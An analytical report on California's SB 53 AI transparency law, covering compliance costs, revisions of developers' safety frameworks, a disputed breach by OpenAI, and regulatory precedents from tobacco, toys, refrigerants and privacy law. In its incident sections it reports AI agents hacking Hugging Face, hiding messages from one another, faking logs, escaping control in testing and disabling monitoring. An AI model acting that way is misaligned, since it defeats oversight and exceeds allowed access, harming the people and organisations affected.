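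Separate state laws could turn a small cost into a serious one. If the first state's law cost a developer $5 million and each of the other 49 states passed a different version that added $500,000, the total would be $29.5 million. That is 5.9 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and about 0.06 per cent for one that earns $47 billion. So far the three states' laws are similar enough that a company can reuse most of its work. Of the differences that the Future of Privacy Forum lists between California's and New York's laws, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is the most likely to strain a small team. The deadline runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, so someone must be available to judge that at any hour.

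Customers could require exempt developers to meet the same duties as those the laws cover. A bank that receives a safety framework from OpenAI might demand one from every AI model supplier, and a small developer without one would lose the sale. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained 2026* argues that the law changes what businesses should ask of their suppliers, and JD Supra expects some exempt companies to consider following it voluntarily. This is thin evidence, because both were advising companies on compliance and Secure Privacy sells compliance software.

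### Developers that publish their weights

SB 53 counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so the duty to publish a transparency report applies to open releases as well as paid services. But a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot enforce its safeguards after release, and it risks a penalty if it overstates them. The trade groups' joint letter requested a limit on responsibility for modified models, which the final text lacks, and the groups warned that its absence would discourage innovation.

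*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that chooses how open to make its AI model and a regulator that sets the level of openness required for an exemption. A developer that stays below that level pays a compliance cost. This resembles the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless the developer makes money from them.

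Suppose a developer would earn 10 from a closed model and 8 from an open one. If compliance costs 3 and only closed models must comply, the developer earns 7 by keeping the model closed and 8 by publishing the weights, so it publishes them. SB 53 doesn't exempt open models. If compliance costs 3 either way, the developer earns 7 from a closed model and 5 from an open one, so it keeps the model closed, as it would have done without the law. A disclosure duty that costs the same for both kinds of release therefore doesn't discourage openness, unless it makes the whole project unprofitable.

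A disclosure law discourages openness if complying costs open developers more. A company that would earn 10 from an open model and 8 from a closed one would stop publishing its weights once openness added more than 2 to its compliance costs. The uncertainty over modified versions adds such a cost and is a sensible reason to amend the law. Incident reporting costs open developers less, because a developer has to report only what it discovers, and it discovers much less about a model that runs on other people's computers. The joint letter gave no example of a developer that had kept its weights private because of such rules.

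### Whether there is an advantage to protect

Excluding rivals mainly benefits an established developer if those rivals would otherwise catch up, and in AI, rivals catch up quickly. By Epoch AI's measure, open models trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this will continue. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but respond that OpenAI had research costs too and that others can now copy DeepSeek's published methods.

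They give two reasons why catching up should remain cheap. Better training methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability about every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends much less than the leader can still come close. Competition has also pushed prices down. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its best public model in January 2025, and $1.25 for a better one that August.

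Staying at the frontier is much harder. Goldstein and Salib count only three or four companies there, and the successful newcomers they cite, OpenAI and Anthropic, have raised tens of billions of dollars. Investors will evidently back a challenger to Google, but a few million dollars a year for compliance is a tiny part of what a challenger needs.

Leading developers have a stronger motive to exclude rivals when their models are cheap to imitate. For example, if a developer earned $1 billion a month from tasks that no open model could yet do, a law that delayed open models by another month would be worth up to $1 billion to it. The developer could afford to lobby hard for such a law.

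Shutting out smaller firms is also less likely to succeed when they can imitate the leader's model cheaply. If a model costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every eight months, a follower could recover a one-off compliance bill of $5 million by starting 18 days later. The leader would also have to hold back many followers at once, including companies abroad, and could do nothing about weights that people had already downloaded. Salop and Scheffman's condition, that the market price must rise by more than the leader's own average cost does, would be hard to meet while customers could switch to a free model a few months behind.

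Compliance costs of $5 million would matter more to the lowest-cost followers, since they would double the cost of a training run like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek avoids these costs because its published runs used too little computing power to meet the threshold. A leading developer that wanted to exclude such companies would therefore push for a much lower computing threshold and no revenue test. The trade groups' objection to the revenue test came closer to that position than Anthropic's federal framework, which would lower the computing threshold but still exempt most small developers.

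Requiring approval before release could protect a leader better, but only if followers waited longer than leaders. If every developer waits two months, open models stay about four months behind. If only the most capable models have to wait, the gap shrinks to about two months. If an overworked regulator approves established companies first, the gap grows.

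## Whether the laws change what developers disclose

If SB 53 requires only what the largest developers already publish, it costs them little, but the public also gains little. The legislature partly accepted Anthropic's claim that leading companies already did much of what the bill required. In a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, it called published safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but added that some developers' reporting was not consistent and sufficient. If the legislature was right, the law should have changed the habits of the companies that disclosed least.

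### Safety frameworks before and after January 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon all had a public safety framework before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so the law did not create the practice, though it may have changed what the frameworks contain. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. Zhu tracked each commitment from version to version and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it or how firmly it bound the company.

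The table shows each company's first revision after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. "Loosened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document or a non-binding section.

| Developer | Revision | Loosened | Tightened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | Version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
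| Microsoft | First version to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI | No new labelled version | – | – | – |
| Amazon | No new labelled version | – | – | – |

Meta's framework grew most, adding 57 commitments, more than the other four companies' frameworks combined. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which asks for a similar document, so California's law is more likely to explain the growth at Meta than at companies that had signed. The cause is still uncertain, because the EU's AI Act applies to Meta anyway and the company may have had its own reasons to rewrite the document. Zhu also counted commitments without judging how demanding they were.

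Anthropic moved the other way, and 56 of its 60 changes to existing commitments loosened them. But it also had more to loosen, since its earlier version contained 69 commitments, while those of the other four companies contained between 39 and 49. A common legal standard might produce this pattern by leading developers that had promised less to add commitments and those that had promised more to cut back. With only five revisions, the pattern could also be due to chance.

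Zhu found that, excluding new commitments, 75 per cent of changes since the frameworks began weakened a commitment. Including new commitments lowers the share to just under half, which is less alarming but still not steady improvement. Weakening was slightly more common before the law took effect than after it, so the law does not seem to have caused it.

These counts are somewhat uncertain because Zhu is the only author and language models did much of the coding, which no second person independently checked. The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, although the results are hardly flattering to Anthropic. When different models repeated the work, their classifications largely matched on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but matched less on how clearly the companies had announced them.

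### What a reader can learn from a revision

A company can meet its duty to justify a material change to its framework with a general explanation that leaves readers to find the changes themselves. Zhu compared each revision with the developer's account of it, where there was one. Developers did not mention 30 per cent of material changes in these accounts, and gave only the general type of another 34 per cent. They omitted or only broadly described 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

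Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less specific. The company had defined it as substantially accelerating progress from 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x". It later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while describing its capability levels as sharpened in its announcement. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly have met the old threshold, but someone would have to judge whether that was substantial enough to meet the new one.

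The law has not visibly helped. In the three revisions before 2026 that came with an account of the changes, developers left out or blurred 60 per cent of material changes. In the five since then, they left out or blurred 67 per cent. Zhu does not claim that the law made things worse, and eight revisions are too few to show that it did. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, since a company knows what it has edited, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions.

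xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, including the one in June 2026, which made 44 material changes. On this evidence, xAI seems to have missed a duty that costs almost nothing to meet. The statute does not define a material modification, so xAI could argue that it had no duty to explain itself, but that would be hard to maintain for a revision of this size.

### New documents and model reports

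The clearest product of SB 53 is the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic, which endorsed the law, published on 19 December 2025. Anthropic described it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) as its answer to the law's main requirement. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control.

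It is harder to say how much of this was new, because Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy on the same subjects. By July 2026 the compliance framework was in its fourth version. Anthropic listed its changes each time, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the list.

The confidential summaries of internal-use risks that SB 53 requires are also new. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) expects that further public reports on these risks would add little cost for companies that already write model cards, because they could draw on the summaries. The paper concedes that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but thinks developers have little incentive to do so because regulators could later compare their statements with the written record. That comparison would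 deter understatement only if somebody eventually found out what the models were doing.

The law's most definite effect on model reports is on their timing. Mondaq's legal summary *California Enacts SB-53* explains that a developer must publish its transparency report before or at the same time as the release, so a company can no longer lawfully release a frontier model and publish the safety results weeks later. Anyone can check this by comparing two dates, which makes the rule easier to police than almost anything in a safety framework. The content requirements are looser. The law firm ZwillGen warns that existing model cards may need more detail to comply, but a card that briefly summarises a weak assessment could still be enough.

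### What the law locks in

A supporter of SB 53 could say that its main benefit would not show up in any comparison of this kind, because a company that the law prevents from ending publication in 2027 looks the same as one that would have kept publishing anyway. Anthropic argued for making existing practices compulsory on these grounds, and there is now some evidence that voluntary practices do erode. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard that Zhu cites, found that developers' transparency improved at first and then declined. In 2026 KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies, had warned that many developers of frontier models were quietly walking back their safety commitments.

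The transparency index covers many subjects that SB 53 does not, such as the data and labour that go into training a model. Comparing disclosure on those subjects with disclosure on the ones the law covers would be a fairer test of the law than a before-and-after count. If developers keep publishing less about training data while their reports on catastrophic risk stay as full as before, the law is probably the reason those reports have held steady. If both decline, the law is having little effect.

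Even a successful lock-in would cover only disclosure, not the practices disclosed. For example, Anthropic pledged in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

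Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments that bound only itself. It argued, much as it did for SB 53, that a company cannot be expected to hold back alone while its rivals continue. But a shared disclosure requirement does not make any company pause, so the law did not replace the commitments Anthropic had given up. Zhu found that, of the policy's 86 material changes, Anthropic clearly identified 28, described 31 only in general terms and left out 27. One omitted change ended its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

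SB 53 allowed all of this. A developer must follow its framework, but it may rewrite the framework at any time. If a company's framework forbids releasing a model until certain safeguards are ready, the company could delete that rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new text and its reasons by 31 March, the end of the 30 days the law allows. The fine is for breaking the framework, and the company would not have broken it. Changing a framework can still attract publicity, as it did for Anthropic.

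The pledge to pause may never have been legally binding, because it was in Anthropic's older voluntary policy, and the company designated a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one that meets the law. A company with two documents can keep its most ambitious promises in the one that the Attorney General probably cannot enforce. Its motive need not be cynical, since a company that faced a lawsuit over every aspiration would soon stop writing them down. Commitments can also move the other way. Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's promises about security audits from the voluntary policy, and they now appear in a compliance document. Zhu counts such moves as loosening, but the public may be better off if only the compliance document is enforceable.

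### The alleged breach by OpenAI

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a high cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

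OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model lacked that ability, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for working autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous.

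The dispute is about the meaning of one phrase, which OpenAI wrote. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases the model, the duty to follow its framework is weaker than it sounds. But OpenAI had to defend its reading in public because the framework now has legal force, and it could have avoided the argument by revising the text a week earlier. The state has made no public finding, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

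A court would have little guidance, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as violating one's own framework "remains legally unclear". Violations are also hard to find, because SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The Codex case, for example, started with a watchdog reading published documents. An outside auditor would have asked OpenAI what the phrase meant before the release. Senator Wiener predicted in February that the outside audits the legislature had removed could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

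### Incident reports and the Hugging Face hack

No incident report under SB 53 is public, and the law does not require the state to publish individual reports. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer that has reported nothing had no reportable incident, misjudged the rules or ignored them. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

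The hearing concerned the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that it had not met the threshold for a report. LawAI reached a similar but less certain conclusion. It found that the hack clearly did not fit three of SB 53's four kinds of incident, which require injury, death or a catastrophe. It doubted that the hack fitted the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, though it might meet parts of the definition. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked some of their activity logs, which resembles deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for very large disasters.

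Mission Local found that the law did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. The law played no part in how the public learned about any of these incidents, and companies could set the terms of disclosure. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face hack, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how it had investigated and fixed the problem, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

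When the state did act, it relied on powers other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI in early October. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about safety. Neither claim is under SB 53. The competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it, but press accounts of the suit mention no such breach.

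OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations, and no penalty under SB 53 is on the public record.

Bonta's complaint alleges that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control on more than 80 occasions in testing, a figure that the company itself had given his office. Most or all of those cases probably fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. If so, the state learned more about such failures from one investigation than it could have from the reporting duty. The suit asks for $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but it also seeks a court order changing how OpenAI works and the surrender of profits, neither of which SB 53 offers.

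Disclosure may still be useful in such cases, because prosecutors can compare a company's published safety promises with what it did. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises deceptive and cites its own report in October that internal agents had disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This gives companies a reason to admit less, so that prosecutors have less to quote. A legal duty to disclose removes that temptation only for the subjects it covers, which probably did not include the monitoring failures.

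### What this means for the competing explanations

The idea that Anthropic used SB 53 to raise its rivals' costs holds only if the law forced a competitor to do something expensive. Meta is the best candidate because it added 57 commitments, but writing them would cost a company of its size little unless they require new tests. xAI should have been another candidate because it had explained its revisions least, but it seems to have still explained nothing, with no visible penalty. If xAI can ignore the law without penalty, the law does not raise its costs.

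The public-interest explanation requires only that the law keep disclosure from falling or improve it at the companies that did least. Meta's additions and the rule on the timing of model reports fit this explanation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law has so far done poorly on incidents, where the state most needed evidence, and somewhat better on published frameworks. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat the level of detail in the frameworks as something the state still has to decide. The results could therefore improve without a new law.

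The weak incident rules give some support to the view that companies back mild laws to keep out strict ones. But the legislature narrowed those rules to satisfy the bill's opponents, and Anthropic is not known to have asked for the change. SB 53 also did not stop Bonta from suing under older and broader laws, though the federal bills might prevent such suits. Anthropic's October draft would have barred state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and a judge who agreed with Bonta could well want to order something close to a suspension.

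## What happened when incumbents in other industries backed rules on themselves

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it will favour the developers that supported it. Other industries have longer records. Philip Morris, Mattel and DuPont each backed all or part of a rule that bound them. The EU's privacy law is a useful comparison because the firms that seemed to gain most from it are not known to have asked for it.

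### Tobacco: Philip Morris and the 2009 Act

In the late 1990s Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, joined other cigarette companies in a lawsuit to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. In February 2000, a month before they won in the Supreme Court, Philip Morris announced that it was open to some regulation by the FDA. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) attributes the change to a decade of severe damage to the company's reputation. The big cigarette makers had agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states and six territories $206 billion, and Philip Morris's stock lost $83 billion in value in 1998 and 1999.

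Philip Morris then worked on the details for years, helping to write bills. Its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill a draft that let smokers keep claiming damages under state law. Its parent company, Altria, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million the industry had spent on lobbying since 2003, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*.

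Barker analysed a bill that failed in 2008. Congress passed a very similar one, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009. The bill let the FDA set standards for what goes into cigarettes, but only Congress could ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine. It exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings and barred the FDA from raising the minimum buying age above 18.

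Philip Morris hoped that backing the bill would bring fewer lawsuits, a better image and one national rule in place of many local ones. It also thought regulation was inevitable and preferred getting it from a Republican Congress to risking something harsher from a Democratic one. Its smaller rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which some people called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", as Oneindia (2007) reported. They mainly feared its limits on advertising, because such limits hurt the best-known brands least. Philip Morris had about 51 per cent of the US market and Reynolds about 28 per cent, according to Investor's Business Daily.

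Barker points out that less advertising would probably also shrink the whole market. If total sales fell by 10 per cent, Philip Morris would have needed almost 57 per cent of the remaining sales to sell as many cigarettes as before. Barker could not fully explain why the industry split.

Much of the public-health community wanted the law too. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had called the company's earlier proposals a sham, said this bill might save millions of lives. Other health experts disagreed, including the FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach. He warned that people might take the agency's involvement to mean that cigarettes were safe, and said the FDA had no expertise in ordinary tobacco products.

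His second warning proved right. Under the law, the FDA reviews tobacco products that were not on the market on 15 February 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that as of 7 January 2013 the FDA had not finished reviewing most of about 3,800 submissions. In nearly all of them, the manufacturer claimed that its product was substantially equivalent to an older one. In late June the FDA made final decisions on six of these, allowing two and refusing four, according to FDA Law Blog (2013). Tobacco Business (2013) reported that both approvals went to Lorillard, which had opposed the bill. GAO found that the FDA still had no deadlines for this type of review a year later.

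A queue like that favours existing brands, and Philip Morris had the biggest, but it would also delay the company's own new products. The figures support the rivals' prediction about how the law would work. They measure delay rather than market share, though, so they don't show that Philip Morris took customers from its rivals.

The law also protected the whole industry from stricter state rules. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical assessment of the Act, notes that the Act overrides state and local product standards, except on fire safety. Before the Act, states could require cigarettes that were less likely to start fires while the industry blocked federal action, because no federal law prevented them.

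### Toys: Mattel's own laboratories

In 2007 companies recalled many Chinese-made toys, including six products from Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price, because of lead contamination. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which set strict limits on lead and phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) and required third-party tests of products for children aged 12 and under. The testing requirement applied to companies "big and small", according to an Associated Press story in Claims Journal (2009).

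The evidence about Mattel is mostly about an exception to this law, not the law itself. *CPSC Exempts Mattel from Toy Testing Requirement*, a law firm's summary of Associated Press reporting, says the company lobbied heavily for an exception and spent $1 million on federal lobbying in 2007. The Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accept a manufacturer's own "firewalled" laboratory. According to The Toy Book, the manufacturer must show that its laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an outside one.

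By August 2009 the CPSC had approved seven of Mattel's laboratories and none belonging to any other company. In April 2010 it voted five to none to approve four more firewalled laboratories. Two were Mattel's, in China and Thailand, and the others belonged to a packaging company and a Chinese printing firm. Other manufacturers could therefore use the exception, but only if they could afford a laboratory.

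Outside testing cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars per product. A $1,000 test adds a tenth of a cent to each doll in a run of a million, and a dollar to each wooden train in a run of a thousand. Mattel would therefore have had an advantage over small toymakers even without the exception, which probably widened it. *CPSIA* (2010), a blog by Mattel's competitor Learning Resources, claims that Mattel's laboratories cost it a fraction of what independent ones charged, but does not give Mattel's actual costs.

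Consumer advocates had wanted outside tests. Don Mays of Consumers Union compared in-house testing to a fox guarding a henhouse, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Mattel answered that its testing was rigorous and that it still sent some products to outside laboratories. The CPSC also required firewalled laboratories to train employees to tell the Commission confidentially about any pressure on their results, according to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*.

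It is still unclear whether those safeguards worked. In a later review, GAO found that the CPSC had only recently begun to analyse safety violations for laboratories owned by manufacturers, and was not doing so for independent or government laboratories. There was therefore no comparison to show whether manufacturers' laboratories missed more unsafe toys than the others.

### Refrigerants: DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

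Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and DuPont was the largest producer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but spent the next decade resisting restrictions.

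Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. US producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market because of consumer pressure and American limits on CFCs in aerosols, while European companies kept selling. CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had found possible substitutes but stopped funding the research because customers would not pay more while CFCs were available.

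In 1985, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1986, DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company announced its support for international limits. Its officials also believed that strict American regulation was coming anyway.

DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs. The substitutes were projected to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and capital to make them. If DuPont sold half as much at five times the price, its revenue would be two and a half times as high. Few buyers had much reason to object, because a refrigerator containing $2 worth of CFCs would cost only $8 to $18 more to make.

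Accounts of DuPont's conduct differ. Smith (1998) says the company lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for a binding agreement and then for a stronger one. *Du Pont*, an advocacy group's case study, says the company campaigned against effective controls even after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It quotes DuPont's 1987 testimony that no immediate crisis required "unilateral regulation".

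Both accounts can be partly right. DuPont wanted limits that would also bind its European competitors, and it opposed an American rule that did not. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances that those competitors would gain no advantage from it. Anthropic used the same level-playing-field argument for SB 53. DuPont also wanted to move more slowly, over 20 to 30 years rather than the ten that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed.

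The Montreal Protocol required CFC production to fall by half by 2000. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its managers later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may well be true, since DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Environmentalists had wanted deeper cuts all along, and David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council told the Los Angeles Times that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all" (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

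In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995. Falkner (2005) argues that businesses, including companies that used CFCs, played a key part in turning a partial agreement into an effective one. Demand for the main CFCs fell even faster than DuPont had expected.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, which eliminated the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on. Small producers, particularly in developing countries, lost the most because they could not make the new chemicals. The treaty therefore protected the big chemical companies to some extent, but it was still worth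 having.

### Privacy: the GDPR and the market for website technology

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect and share the personal data of people in the EU. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. Google and Facebook, which together took 56 per cent of global spending on digital advertising, were obvious targets. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, a legal analysis, expected them to try to blunt the law's effects. Because this prediction concerns enforcement, it is only indirect evidence of what the two companies wanted before the EU passed the law, but it suggests that they had not sought it.

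Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied what happened under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Removing overlaps and failures left 27,303 sites. Software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded which outside suppliers, or vendors, the browser contacted. It did this 14 times between late May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect, and early December.

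They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. A vendor's market share was its share of all links between websites and vendors.

| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
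| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week, websites cut their vendors by about 15 per cent and concentration rose by 17 per cent. Sites dropped small vendors first. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the other vendors would have fallen by 6 per cent.

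The two companies lost business in absolute terms. The share of sites using Facebook's services fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent, but Facebook's share of all links rose slightly because other vendors lost more. Concentration rose by a similar amount on sites with and without the pop-up tools that ask visitors for consent. Johnson and colleagues therefore attribute the rise to the websites' own choices. A website may have trusted a large vendor to comply with the law, or preferred its product.

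The effect on the whole market had disappeared by the end of the year. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration was still 6.3 per cent higher on the sites scanned both times. These figures have no proper control group, because the law also affected how sites outside Europe treated European visitors. Vendor use had been growing by about 6 per cent a year, so its return to the old level could hide a lasting reduction. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have learned that they could ignore the rules. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites the 17 per cent rise as evidence that smaller firms are increasingly disadvantaged, but that conclusion is too strong because the increase had mostly vanished within seven months.

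### What carries over to AI disclosure laws

The GDPR increased market concentration, at least briefly, although the biggest companies had not sponsored it. DuPont backed a treaty that served its interests and also protected the ozone layer. Who benefits from a rule is therefore not a reliable sign of who asked for it or whether it is worth having.

DuPont gained because a ban forced its customers to buy something more expensive. SB 53 bans no product, and Anthropic has no substitute to sell to people who lose access to a model because of the law. The toy law required even the smallest toymaker to test its products, while SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. Mattel's experience is more relevant to audits. Illinois bars a financial interest between a developer and its auditor, so a large developer could not do what Mattel did unless legislators or regulators later allowed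 an exception.

Websites could be fined for sharing visitors' data with their vendors, which gave them a reason to drop vendors they did not trust. SB 53 does not make customers responsible for an AI developer's failures. A bank might still ask a small AI company for a safety framework, but it has much less reason to stop using that company than websites had to stop using small advertising vendors.

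The tobacco case is more relevant to the stronger rules that Anthropic has since proposed than to SB 53. The FDA's backlog is evidence for David Sacks's warning that approval of AI models would create long queues, particularly because an AI regulator would also have to build expertise from scratch. The tobacco law's bar on state standards resembles the ceiling in Anthropic's October draft, and the whole industry could benefit from such a bar, including the companies that opposed the law.

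These four cases cannot show how often a rule that incumbents support also shields them. They are well known because people argued about them, and law reviews rarely cover a large company's support for an uncontroversial rule. Even if four rules picked at random included two that shielded incumbents, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. Estimating the rate would require a list of every rule of some kind that leading companies endorsed over a given period, with market shares before and after each one. Whoever compiled it would also have to decide how to count a case like DuPont's, where the rule protected both the large producers and the public.
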